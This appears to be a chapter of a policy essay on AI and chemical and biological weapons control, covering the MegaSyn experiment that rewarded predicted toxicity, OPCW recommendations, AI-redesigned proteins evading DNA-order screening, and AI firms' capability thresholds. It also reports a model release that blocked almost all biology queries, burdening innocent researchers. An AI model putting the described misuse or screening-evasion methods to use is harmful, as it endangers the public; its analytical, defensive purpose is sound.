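In all the cases so far, the poison existed before anyone had to decide whether it was a chemical weapon. But in 2021, a small American company presented a list of possible new poisons that existed only as computer output.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs to treat rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 the organisers of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on how new science affects the chemical and biological weapons treaties, asked the company to talk about how AI for drug discovery might be misused. "The thought had never previously struck us," the researchers wrote, as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to test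 the idea. They described the result with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022).

The company's generative model, MegaSyn, normally proposes possible medicines. It scores each molecule on its predicted effect on a chosen target in the body and penalises predicted toxicity. The researchers had already used it to look for drugs that act on the same target as the nerve agent VX, since such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease. For the experiment, they rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it and asked for molecules similar to VX.

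A 2015 Mac generated 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included VX, although the researchers had not entered its exact structure. They also included other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, a good number of which the model predicted to be more toxic than VX. Urbina found it unsettling that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before."

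The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, and they decided not to use the computer to narrow down the list. They later briefed the White House on their findings.

### From a prediction to a weapon

The study shows only that a model predicted that the 40,000 molecules were toxic. It does not show whether they are toxic, whether anyone could make them or whether they would work as weapons. King's College London, where Lentzos works, overstated the result when it announced that the software had generated 40,000 molecules "that were highly toxic".

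The model generated VX without being given its structure, so it had evidently learned something about nerve agents. This gives its predictions some credibility. But the researchers had directed the search towards VX, so the result is weaker evidence that the predictions are right for the unfamiliar molecules.

Models that predict toxicity have become quite accurate. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board, cites a 2018 study in which one such model averaged 87 percent accuracy across nine kinds of animal toxicity test. When laboratories repeated the animal tests, the results agreed only 81 percent of the time.

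A model with 87 percent accuracy can still be wrong about most of the molecules it flags as toxic. Suppose it correctly classifies 87 percent of toxic molecules and 87 percent of harmless ones, and 100 molecules in a batch of 10,000 are as toxic as a nerve agent. The model flags 87 of those 100, but also 1,287 of the other 9,900, so about 94 percent of the flagged molecules are false positives. If half the batch were that toxic, only 13 percent would be false positives. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for the 40,000 molecules, and a model may do worse on molecules unlike any in its training data.

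It was also unclear whether anyone could make the generated molecules. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a critical reply to the study, pointed out that no model could reliably judge whether a molecule was practical to produce, and that drug companies often abandon promising compounds because they are not. That objection is somewhat weaker now. The OPCW working group cites a 2025 paper by Gao, Luo and Coley on generative models that propose only molecules they can also suggest a way to make. It also notes that several AI-designed drugs have reached the second phase of clinical trials, so chemists can make some generated molecules, and companies think they work well enough to test on patients. However, those companies employ skilled chemists, and the group reports that the early stages take two to three years even in the fastest projects.

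A weapon also has to survive storage, reach its victims and not harm the people who handle it. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the security researcher Kosal says this is difficult with known chemicals and harder with new ones whose properties nobody has studied. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice".

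Someone who wanted a chemical weapon might not bother with a new molecule. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) notes that the routes to traditional agents are known and easier to follow than new ones. Von Csefalvay adds that existing agents are deadly enough, and that poisoning by a new agent acting on the same target as VX could be treated with the same antidotes. These arguments are persuasive when applied to a group that wants to kill as many people as possible.

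That argument is less persuasive when a government wants to poison one person and deny responsibility. Navalny's poisoners used unscheduled chemicals twice, but they didn't need a generative model to find them, because chemists already knew about Novichoks and epibatidine.

Von Csefalvay conceded that criminals would be interested in an agent they could make without any listed chemical, but maintained that the models of 2022 did not help with that. Four years later, the working group regards finding routes that avoid listed chemicals as a realistic use of AI, so this part of the sceptical case has held up least well.

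According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, the danger lies in how easily the researchers redirected the software, whether or not the particular molecules were toxic. That reading of the experiment seems right, but how much that ease matters depends on whether the later steps, which the experiment did not include, are getting easier too.

### Laboratories that work by remote instruction

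Chemists learn much of their craft by doing it, especially how to rescue a reaction that goes wrong. The OPCW working group lists this tacit knowledge, along with precursors, equipment and supply chains, among the historical barriers to making chemical weapons illegally. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review of AI in chemistry, agrees that such barriers still limit the risk but finds that AI models are "progressively overcoming" them. It cites biology evaluations in which general-purpose models helped with troubleshooting, although those results may not carry over to chemistry.

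Planning software now works backwards from a target molecule to simpler starting materials and proposes the steps in between. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and the provider's robots carry out the experiment. In a self-driving laboratory, software also reads the results and chooses the next experiment. The working group describes AI agents that can coordinate this cycle for long periods with little human guidance.

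Together, these services could in principle let someone design a complex molecule and have it made without handling any chemicals. The group infers this mostly from what legitimate chemists do, and it says that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research. It cites a 2025 review by Tobias and Wahab, which judged the safety and security concerns manageable if people remain clearly accountable and the computers are secure.

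Outsourced chemical synthesis also predates robotic labs. According to the 2022 study, many companies already made molecules to order, with "few if any checks" against extremely toxic new ones.

Working remotely through a cloud laboratory removes some of the signals that police and customs officers look for. Someone who sets up a secret laboratory has to buy precursors, glassware and protective equipment, but a cloud laboratory's customer buys none of these, and the provider's purchases look like those of any busy laboratory. The working group therefore warns that monitoring purchases "may provide only a partial picture".

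The provider, by contrast, handles every material, can record every instruction and can refuse a job. Unlike the sellers and neighbours in Bond's case, it is well placed to stop a poisoning early. There also seem to be few cloud laboratories. The American research institute RAND identified only 15 such organisations in 2025, so governments could talk to every one. It is harder to give the provider a reason to ask questions when the molecule is on no list.

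### 40,000 molecules and one amendment

MegaSyn generated about 6,700 molecules an hour. The Convention's members have amended the schedules once since 1997, and the new entries took effect 826 days after the Salisbury attack. In that time, one old computer running at MegaSyn's rate would generate about 130 million candidates. Many would be duplicates or useless, but there would still be too many for a committee to list one by one.

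The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't need a new schedule entry for every molecule a model generates, because a single entry can cover a whole family. Schedule 1 lists VX as an example of one such family. Since the researchers asked for molecules similar to VX, some of the 40,000 their model generated probably belong to that family and are therefore already scheduled. Outsiders cannot count them because the researchers withheld the details.

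MegaSyn can generate molecules outside the families that the schedules cover, because it scores predicted effects, while schedule entries describe structures. According to the OPCW working group, the known agents have "thousands of potential analogues" that may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. The group gives no test results to support the figure, so this is another prediction. Valenzuela-Tapia and colleagues also find the schedules too rigid for structurally new substances.

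Family entries for finished agents do not solve the problem of unscheduled precursors. The schedules include precursors partly so that a suspicious purchase or an undeclared stock can expose a weapons programme before it has produced any agent. If planning software finds a route to a Schedule 1 agent that starts from unscheduled chemicals, that early warning is lost. The general purpose criterion still covers those chemicals, but a supplier who receives an order for one cannot easily tell what the buyer intends.

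### The OPCW working group's advice

The OPCW's working group on AI met during 2025 and reported in March 2026. Its 15 members came from universities, industry and the organisation's scientific advisers. Many of its 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process declarations from member states, some of them handwritten. The group could offer only limited remedies for misuse by others because, as it acknowledges, the OPCW has no mandate to govern it.

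The group wants the OPCW to keep a current list of vendors that sell or give away AI tools for planning syntheses, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification. The OPCW would contact those vendors and explain the Convention. The group suggests vendors could check who their users are and sometimes what they want the tool for, and block attempts to design especially hazardous chemicals. Vendors could also test models for dangerous abilities before release, as others have proposed for biological models.

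"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery," the 2022 study, had similarly proposed that companies vet users, offer models through a controlled online connection and set up a hotline for reporting people who were developing poisons. Von Csefalvay replied that such rules would obstruct honest research without stopping a determined state. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation could be premature until somebody showed that the technology helped people make weapons.

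Von Csefalvay is right about states, which have their own chemists and can build their own models. Checks on users could be more effective against individuals and small groups, who depend on other people's tools. Asking customers to identify themselves is a modest burden. But some planning tools are open-source programs that run on the user's own computer, where no vendor can supervise their use.

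A filter that blocks hazardous designs also needs a way to recognise them. One that relies on the Convention's schedules misses new molecules. Filtering by predicted toxicity will catch more of them, but it will also catch many cancer drugs and pesticides, so somebody will have to find out what each molecule is for.

The same question comes up in the group's list of possible signs of misuse, which it wants the OPCW to develop with experts from member states. The draft has four signs:

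- someone acquires or makes toxic chemicals, or new relatives of them, "without legitimate context";
- a synthesis platform receives unusual patterns of queries;
- someone uses anonymous access for sensitive queries;
- someone rapidly prototypes new precursors or intermediates.

These are reasonable grounds for asking questions, but they prove little. Drug companies routinely prototype new intermediates, and a company might hide its identity from a vendor to protect a trade secret. Deciding whether there is a "legitimate context" means judging purpose, so an official who uses the list has to apply a test very like the general purpose criterion to a stranger's computer records.

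The 2022 experiment would probably not have produced any of the signs. It ran on the company's own software, so no outside platform received a query, and Urbina described it as similar to the company's normal work.

### A map of dangerous molecules

The working group also recommends that the OPCW explore using these tools for defence, to "systematically understand and map the chemical space surrounding known chemical warfare agents". The map could include new ways to make the agents, particularly from unscheduled chemicals, and predictions of how toxic, stable and detectable molecules would be.

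The OPCW has good reasons to want AI models that predict the properties of toxic chemicals. Its reference library of measurements covers fewer than 5,000 substances. AI models can now predict what an instrument would record for a molecule that nobody has made, so chemists could recognise a new agent without a reference sample. Predictions could also help inspectors choose protective equipment for the agents added to the Convention's schedules in 2020, about which little information is public, and help members decide which chemicals to add next.

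But the finished map would be very useful to a poisoner, because it could show which molecules are likely to be most toxic, which are hardest to detect and how to make them without controlled chemicals. The 2022 drug-discovery researchers refused to narrow down their own list even on a computer, and the map would be largely the product of such narrowing. It would also become more dangerous as it became more accurate. The group rightly insists that chemists validate AI models before inspectors rely on them, but validation would also spare an attacker the work of sorting real poisons from false alarms.

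The recommendation does not mention this hazard or specify who could see the results. The OPCW keeps sensitive data on computers with no connection to outside networks, which helps against hackers. However, its members include governments that other members accuse of using chemical weapons. The map would also be of little use unless it were shared outside the OPCW, because national laboratories would need the predicted measurements and customs officers would need the names of precursors.

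Sharing only the predicted measurements might not keep the molecules secret either. The working group reports that AI models can now work out a likely structure from such measurements with high accuracy.

Western governments faced a similar choice with the Novichoks in 1993 and kept quiet. People with the right skills can now generate candidates themselves, so secrecy protects less than it did. That is a good reason to be relaxed about a raw list of predictions, but a poor reason to publish a list that experts have checked and ranked.

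A more limited project would keep many of the benefits. The OPCW could make its predictions when an unexplained sample arrives, instead of keeping a permanent catalogue. It could warn suppliers about a particular precursor without describing the route, and propose adding a family of chemicals to the schedules without revealing which members appear most dangerous. The OPCW would lose some early warning, and an investigation might take longer.

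Laboratory checks would create another problem, because chemists would have to make some of the new agents. The Convention permits this as protective work, but even the small amount needed for a test can kill someone, so another government could reasonably suspect a different aim.

### The law on molecules that nobody has made

None of the 40,000 molecules was a chemical weapon when the computer generated it, because a structure in a file cannot poison anyone. Brackmann and colleagues, including Invernizzi, pointed out soon after the study appeared that a molecule would become a chemical weapon if somebody made it to hurt people.

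The treaty may apply even before anyone makes the chemical. Article I prohibits developing chemical weapons as well as producing them, so a government that used a generative model to choose a poison for its army would arguably already be in breach. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals ran its model to warn people about misuse, which is a peaceful purpose. That difference in purpose would separate the two cases even if the software and results were the same, as it does when a waterworks and an artillery depot hold the same chlorine.

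The types and quantities test is much weaker here, because a file contains no amount of chemical to compare with a stated need. The software's settings are better evidence in one respect, since they show that the user was looking for toxicity, but they do not show why.

Generative models don't change the definition of a chemical weapon, but they weaken the practical safeguards around it. The schedules cover a smaller share of the molecules that someone might try, it is harder to tell from purchases who is making them, and a lack of training stops fewer people. This last change is the hardest to measure. Brackmann and colleagues note that people once feared 3D printers would give anyone the equipment to make chemical weapons, which had not happened by 2022. This is only partly reassuring, because drug companies have a strong commercial interest in software that designs potent molecules and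 finds cheap ways to make them.

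## AI-designed proteins and the screening of DNA orders

Some poisons, such as ricin, are proteins. A biologist who wants a protein usually orders DNA that encodes it and puts the DNA into cells, which then make the protein. Companies that make DNA to order can therefore refuse dangerous jobs, as cloud laboratories can. Many DNA companies, especially the largest, already check both the order and the customer, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

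DNA synthesis companies screen orders for "sequences of concern", meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Someone has to define these sequences before software can search for them, and the definition has to work for proteins that nobody has made yet.

### How a match by similarity works

DNA is a string of four chemical units called nucleotides. Each group of three specifies one amino acid, and a protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that screening software compares an order with a database of known sequences, first as DNA and then as the protein it would encode. The second comparison matters because different strings of DNA can encode the same protein.

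Under the usual rule, called best match, the software finds the database entry that most resembles the order. If that entry belongs to a listed pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order for a specialist to review. If that entry is harmless, the order goes ahead. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond sequence similarity* that this check is supposed to rule out danger, but in practice rules out only known hazards and their close variants.

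Sequence similarity is a good guide to the function of natural proteins, because related proteins inherit much of the same sequence. It is less reliable for the output of biological design tools, which are AI models specialised in designing proteins, genomes or other biological structures. A protein's function depends on its folded shape and on the amino acids at certain critical positions, so a design tool can often change many of the other amino acids while preserving the function.

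Suppose a listed toxin has 300 amino acids. A natural variant might share 285 of them, or 95 percent, which any screening software would detect. A redesigned version might share only 120, or 40 percent, and still do the same harm. If a company screening DNA orders flagged every protein that was at least 40 percent similar, it would also stop many harmless ones that share a distant ancestor with the toxin.

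### The 2025 test and its sequel

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested how serious this weakness was. According to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*, the researchers used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems. The systems could not reliably detect the variants and missed thousands of them.

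The researchers then worked with the screening providers to update the software. GlobalSpec reported that the updated tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. These were the variants that a computer analysis rated more likely to keep the original protein's function.

Like the 40,000 molecules in the drug-discovery experiment, these variants were predictions. The study did not establish whether any of them worked, so the 3 percent could include many usable toxins or none. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, was somewhat reassuring. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite that study as evidence that the design tools tested may not be able to change a protein enough to escape the updated software while keeping it working. Using stand-ins is a sensible precaution,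 but the result may not carry over exactly to toxins or to newer design tools.

In the 2026 study, the team cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments to test whether the software could recognise short pieces of redesigned genes. Two of the four updated tools still worked well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides. A third missed too many dangerous fragments and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better.

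All the screening tools flagged fewer fragments as the resemblance to the natural protein decreased. Updates can only postpone this problem while the software relies on resemblance. Wittmann and colleagues think today's design tools are largely unable to produce working proteins different enough to evade the software, but expect screening by similarity to become less effective as those tools improve. Baum, Berlips and colleagues, who built the screening system described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026), also expect screening to become gradually less effective, although they think it may keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years.

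The team restricted access to its data because a collection of designs that screening misses would be useful to an attacker. Anyone who wants the 2026 data must request it from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an organisation in Geneva. This makes the results harder for outsiders to check, but the restriction seems justified. The OPCW could use a similar arrangement for the map of toxic chemicals that its AI working group proposed.

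### Three definitions of a dangerous sequence

The software updates made the tools better at recognising disguised versions of listed proteins, but did not settle which sequences should count as dangerous. Biologists have three main ways of deciding, and each tends to produce its own errors.

| A sequence is of concern if | Hazards it misses | Harmless orders it flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It comes from a named organism | Those from unlisted organisms, or from no organism at all | Routine genes of listed organisms |
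| It resembles a listed sequence | Proteins with the same function but a different sequence | Harmless relatives of listed proteins |
| A model predicts that it has a harmful function | Functions that nobody included or that the model predicts badly | Proteins that the model misjudges |

Most companies combine the first two. They use a list of organisms and toxins to define what is dangerous, and similarity to decide whether an order counts as one of them.

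Flagging DNA orders by organism causes many false alarms because much of a pathogen's DNA has routine functions that harmless species also need. In *The Case for Limiting "Sequences of Concern" to Those with Demonstrated Pathogenic Function*, Godbold, Ternus and colleagues propose that a non-viral sequence should count as a concern only if published research has shown that its closest match does something harmful. Those with unknown functions "must be considered innocent". For viruses, they would still rely heavily on the organism's name.

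That rule is reasonable for an obscure gene from a soil bacterium but much riskier for a protein that a design tool has just produced, because the lack of published evidence that the protein is harmful shows only that it is new. Applying the rule to new proteins would repeat the mistake of treating the Convention's schedules as the definition of a chemical weapon.

Experts also disagree about sequences that already exist. Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, assembled 1.1 million test sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, their uncontrolled relatives and other sources. Four screening systems agreed on more than 80 percent of them, leaving up to 220,000 in dispute. The researchers then consulted specialists and wrote a common set of rules, which reduced the number of disputed sequences by 44.3 percent for controlled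 viruses but by only 10.7 percent overall.

A functional definition most closely resembles the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical. It would cover a redesigned toxin as soon as somebody designed it. However, the treaty's drafters could rely on chemists to test a sample and determine whether a particular substance is toxic. A DNA company has to decide before the protein exists, so it has to predict whether the protein would be toxic.

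### Screening rules in the United States, Britain and Europe

Official screening rules have relied mainly on the names of listed agents and on sequence similarity. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the United States' 2024 framework treated a sequence as being of concern if its best match was a federally regulated agent, unless an identical sequence also occurred in an unregulated organism or toxin. The framework was due to add a functional test in October 2026. *New and Revised Gene Ontology Biological Process Terms Describe Multiorganism Interactions* explains that it would then have covered sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity in humans, whatever species they came from. The government's 2023 guidance had already recommended screening for such sequences "as soon as it is practical".

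On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a new national policy. Recipients of federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The same rule applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

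NIST will maintain the list and the algorithm that determine which sequences are of concern. This suggests that it will start with known agents and sequences similar to them, although it could presumably add predicted functions later. An advantage over the Convention's schedules is that NIST, as a technical agency, can revise its list without waiting for 193 governments. But its duties depend on available funding, and 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts it will get the money in time.

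The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to take back benchtop machines already in use. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that its obligations fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of design tools. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), from scientists, technologists and former officials, had asked lawmakers in June 2026 to make screening mandatory. Members of both houses of Congress have introduced bills on the subject, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier and lets NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

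Britain issued guidance in 2024 that uses the best-match rule, and the European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act in 2025. Abel and colleagues cite both as support for moving towards functional screening, but *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* finds that British, European, American and New Zealand efforts still centre on databases of sequences from selected pathogens. Governments seem to accept that function matters but still base their rules on lists of named pathogens, probably because suppliers can already comply with a list.

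A common international standard might not require another treaty. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American screening rules to keep access to the American market. Baum and colleagues suggest that members of the Biological Weapons Convention may already have a duty to require screening if it is free.

### Building a filter for function

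No model can reliably determine what any given protein does, but Abel and colleagues argue that a filter only has to determine whether a company can confidently rule out one particular harmful function, such as disabling the machinery that cells use to make proteins. A small model can learn to do this from examples of proteins with and without the function. The company would fill the order if the model ruled out the function, and send it to a specialist if the function was likely or the result was uncertain.

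They would begin with protein toxins, which scientists understand relatively well, and then add the proteins that viruses use to enter cells. More complicated functions, such as suppressing the immune system, would come later. They think this is feasible because working proteins are very rare, and the physical requirements that make them rare also produce patterns that a model can learn. Even for a simple task such as binding to another molecule, fewer than one sequence in 100 billion may work.

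False alarms accumulate as a company adds screening models. If it runs 100 models that each wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless orders, and their errors are independent, about 63 percent of harmless orders will trigger at least one alarm. Even with an error rate of 0.1 percent, nearly 10 percent will. Abel and colleagues therefore suggest eventually combining models that predict different properties into a single risk profile.

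Most experimental data come from natural proteins and their close mutants, so predictions are also likely to be least accurate for the novel designs that matter most here. Wittmann and colleagues judged that none of the early function-predicting systems was ready for operational use. Abel and colleagues are more optimistic and note that some tools already include elements of function prediction. A filter that recognises a few well-studied toxins seems realistic in the near term, but one that recognises all harmful proteins does not.

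Such a filter would need regular updates, and companies would have to share them. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi write in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that a weakness in one screening tool often affects others. If only one company fixed a flaw, a poisoner could still order from its competitors. A consortium founded in 2024 now maintains a shared definition of sequences of concern and coordinates the response when someone finds a flaw.

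Updates can be shared without being published. Abel and colleagues propose that secure institutions keep the training data and give trusted companies only the finished model, so that a company could screen for variants of a toxin without seeing them. This would ease the dilemma that kept the Novichoks off the schedules in 1993, because a filter can work while its contents stay secret. But a customer whose order is wrongly blocked would find the decision hard to challenge.

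### Who is ordering, and why

Even a perfect functional filter would show only that a protein is dangerous. A laboratory developing an antidote may need the gene for the toxin, and its order could be identical to a poisoner's. To tell them apart, the company has to check who the customer is, whether the institution is genuine and whether the stated research purpose is plausible. These checks play the same role as the Convention's exception for permitted purposes, and they provide the company's main evidence of intent.

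The types and quantities test is only partly useful for DNA. A reviewer can ask whether a toxin gene suits the project the customer describes, but the amount ordered means little because a laboratory can make as much DNA as it needs from a tiny sample.

Customer checks are also poorly standardised. In *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, Beal and Alexanian (2025) described the standards for flagging orders and checking customers as "under-defined". According to NTI, companies decide case by case when an order resembles nothing in nature. NTI has proposed a standard for the information that should accompany designed sequences. Wittmann and colleagues expect companies will also need to look at the customer and related orders when a fragment is too short to reveal its function.

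A credential check can exclude someone who has no laboratory and no explanation for the order, but it is less effective against a qualified person with a private motive. Carol Anne Bond was a microbiologist and might well have passed such a check.

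## Capability thresholds set by AI companies

The developer of a general-purpose AI model has to make its main safety decision before it knows who will use the model or for what, whereas a DNA company can examine each order and ask who sent it. Many AI developers therefore promise in writing to add safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, whatever its users intend. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and finds that these thresholds are a common element.

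The Chemical Weapons Convention's nearest equivalent to these thresholds is the one-tonne limit in its definition of a production facility, which is based on how much a plant could make. An inspector can calculate that amount in tonnes. AI companies describe a model's capacity to help someone poison people in words, because there is no comparable unit for it.

### What the thresholds cover

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has two capability levels. A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has one threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Anthropic's model reports call these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

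| Threshold | Who gets help | With what | How much help | How severe the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Creating "known biological or chemical threats" | "Meaningful" assistance compared with the tools of 2021 | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert | Developing a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Enough to "enable" the expert; no baseline year | For example, comparable to a new pathogen in the most dangerous US category |
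| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining known weapons, and deploying them | "Significantly help"; no baseline year | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and deploying a novel weapon | Replacing a world-leading specialist, compared with the best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

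A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it could use connected laboratory equipment to make a "regulated or novel biological threat" with no human involved.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The company calls its thresholds critical capability levels. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, those for misuse cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The framework's September 2025 edition explains that staff set the levels by identifying the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and working out the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to follow one. This is a sensible way to analyse a known route to a known weapon, but it sets no critical level for a path that nobody has foreseen, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention's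 schedules have no entry for an agent that nobody has invented.

The cyber thresholds, by contrast, don't depend on who is using the model. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for misaligned AI and automated research but none for cyberattacks. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls that omission odd but acknowledges the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to warrant a threshold.

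The thresholds for chemical weapons mostly address non-state actors, who killed very few of the victims described so far. OpenAI names terrorism by "non-state actors" as the main risk at its High threshold. But governments, which already had chemists, carried out nearly all the attacks in Syria and almost certainly carried out the poisonings in Russia and England. A state laboratory might gain a great deal from a model even if a novice could not use the model's advice.

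The severity limits exclude even more. The attacks at Douma and in England both fell far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, though OpenAI has other safeguards against smaller harms. Anthropic's limit for novel weapons is higher still, at consequences like those of COVID-19. Poisons do not spread from person to person, so it is hard to see how any chemical weapon could reach that limit. Anthropic's threshold therefore applies almost entirely to biological weapons in practice, although it nominally includes chemical ones.

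A company that always used last year's model as its baseline could release a long series of models, none of which crossed the threshold, while novices steadily became more dangerous. A fixed baseline year prevents this. Suppose 2 in 100 novices could make a given agent with the tools of 2021, 8 in 100 with last year's best model and 9 in 100 with a new one. The new model increases the success rate by only an eighth compared with last year, but makes success four and a half times as likely compared with 2021.

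### Where a known threat ends and a novel one begins

OpenAI's High level covers an increase in existing dangers, and its Critical level covers a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent". There is good reason to treat new threats as worse, because the antidotes and laboratory reference samples that exist for nerve agents may not exist for something new. But the framework does not define "known" or "novel", and many cases in the history of chemical weapons could be either.

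Epibatidine was already a known compound when it was first used as a murder weapon. The Novichok that poisoned Navalny in 2020 was unlisted but related to listed agents. A redesigned toxin has a new sequence but works the same way as the original, and sarin made from unscheduled chemicals would be a known agent made by a new method.

A useful test of novelty would be whether existing defences still work. By that standard, a new nerve agent that responds to the usual antidotes is close to a known threat. A disguised toxin is novel for a DNA supplier whose software misses it, but not for the doctor who treats the victim. The result therefore depends on which defence is meant, and it changes as defences improve. The test can still guide decisions about safeguards, but it does not set a fixed line that a company could cross on a particular day.

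Between OpenAI's two levels, the user also changes from novice to expert and the threat from known to novel. A model that helps only experts, and only with known agents, fits neither level well, and neither does one that helps a novice make an obscure toxin that could kill a few people. The condition about laboratory equipment covers only biological threats, so a system that made a nerve agent from start to finish in an automated laboratory would not meet it.

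### Three hypothetical models

The companies wrote their lower thresholds for cases such as a model that teaches people with chemistry degrees to make sarin, a Schedule 1 chemical. OpenAI would rate the model High if it helped meaningfully more than the tools of 2021 did. Anthropic's threshold also requires that the model help people deploy the weapon. A model that taught the chemistry very well but was useless for every later step could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

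Suppose another model helps an experienced chemist find a lethal compound that is on none of the treaty's schedules. Under the treaty, that compound is a chemical weapon as soon as someone makes it to hurt people. The model would be useful to a government planning a deniable poisoning, but it might not cross any company's threshold. It would not meet the wording of OpenAI's High threshold, because the user is not a novice and the threat is not already known. It probably would not meet the Critical threshold either, because a poison that cannot spread is hardly comparable to a new plague. To cross Anthropic's threshold, it would have to replace a world-leading specialist through the whole process and threaten harm on the scale of a pandemic.

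Suppose instead that a model produces 40,000 plausible designs, as MegaSyn did in 2021, and nobody can tell which of them would work. The model has not clearly enabled anyone to develop a threat, and nobody has done the "verification and validation" that Anthropic includes in its definition of the novel threshold. Both companies could reasonably conclude that the model was below their thresholds, even if a hundred of the designs were as deadly as VX. Chemists would have to make the compounds to find out. A model has either crossed a threshold or not, so when nobody knows which, the outcome depends on which the company assumes until someone proves otherwise.

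### Safeguards without proof

Companies have often been cautious when unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, although it was uncertain whether the model needed them, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic’s CB-2 gap shows biorisk*. The protections include classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level in biology.

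OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the same reasoning. Astra scored above OpenAI's cut-offs on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, so the company treated it "precautionarily" as High. OpenAI added that studies of people working in real laboratories might change that conclusion.

Precaution is fairly easy at the lower threshold, where the safeguards already exist, but harder at CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, had not crossed CB-2 either.

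As a precaution, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries in Fable 5, the version of the model it released for general use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that it did this because sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The block must have inconvenienced biologists, nearly all of whom had innocent questions.

gentic.news argues that thresholds are biased towards a finding of "not crossed" because the evidence is so hard to obtain, and that intermediate warning levels would correct this. The argument is persuasive for novel weapons, where the most convincing test would be to build one. A warning level would let a company respond to partial evidence openly, instead of finding that a model is below the threshold and then adding safeguards anyway.

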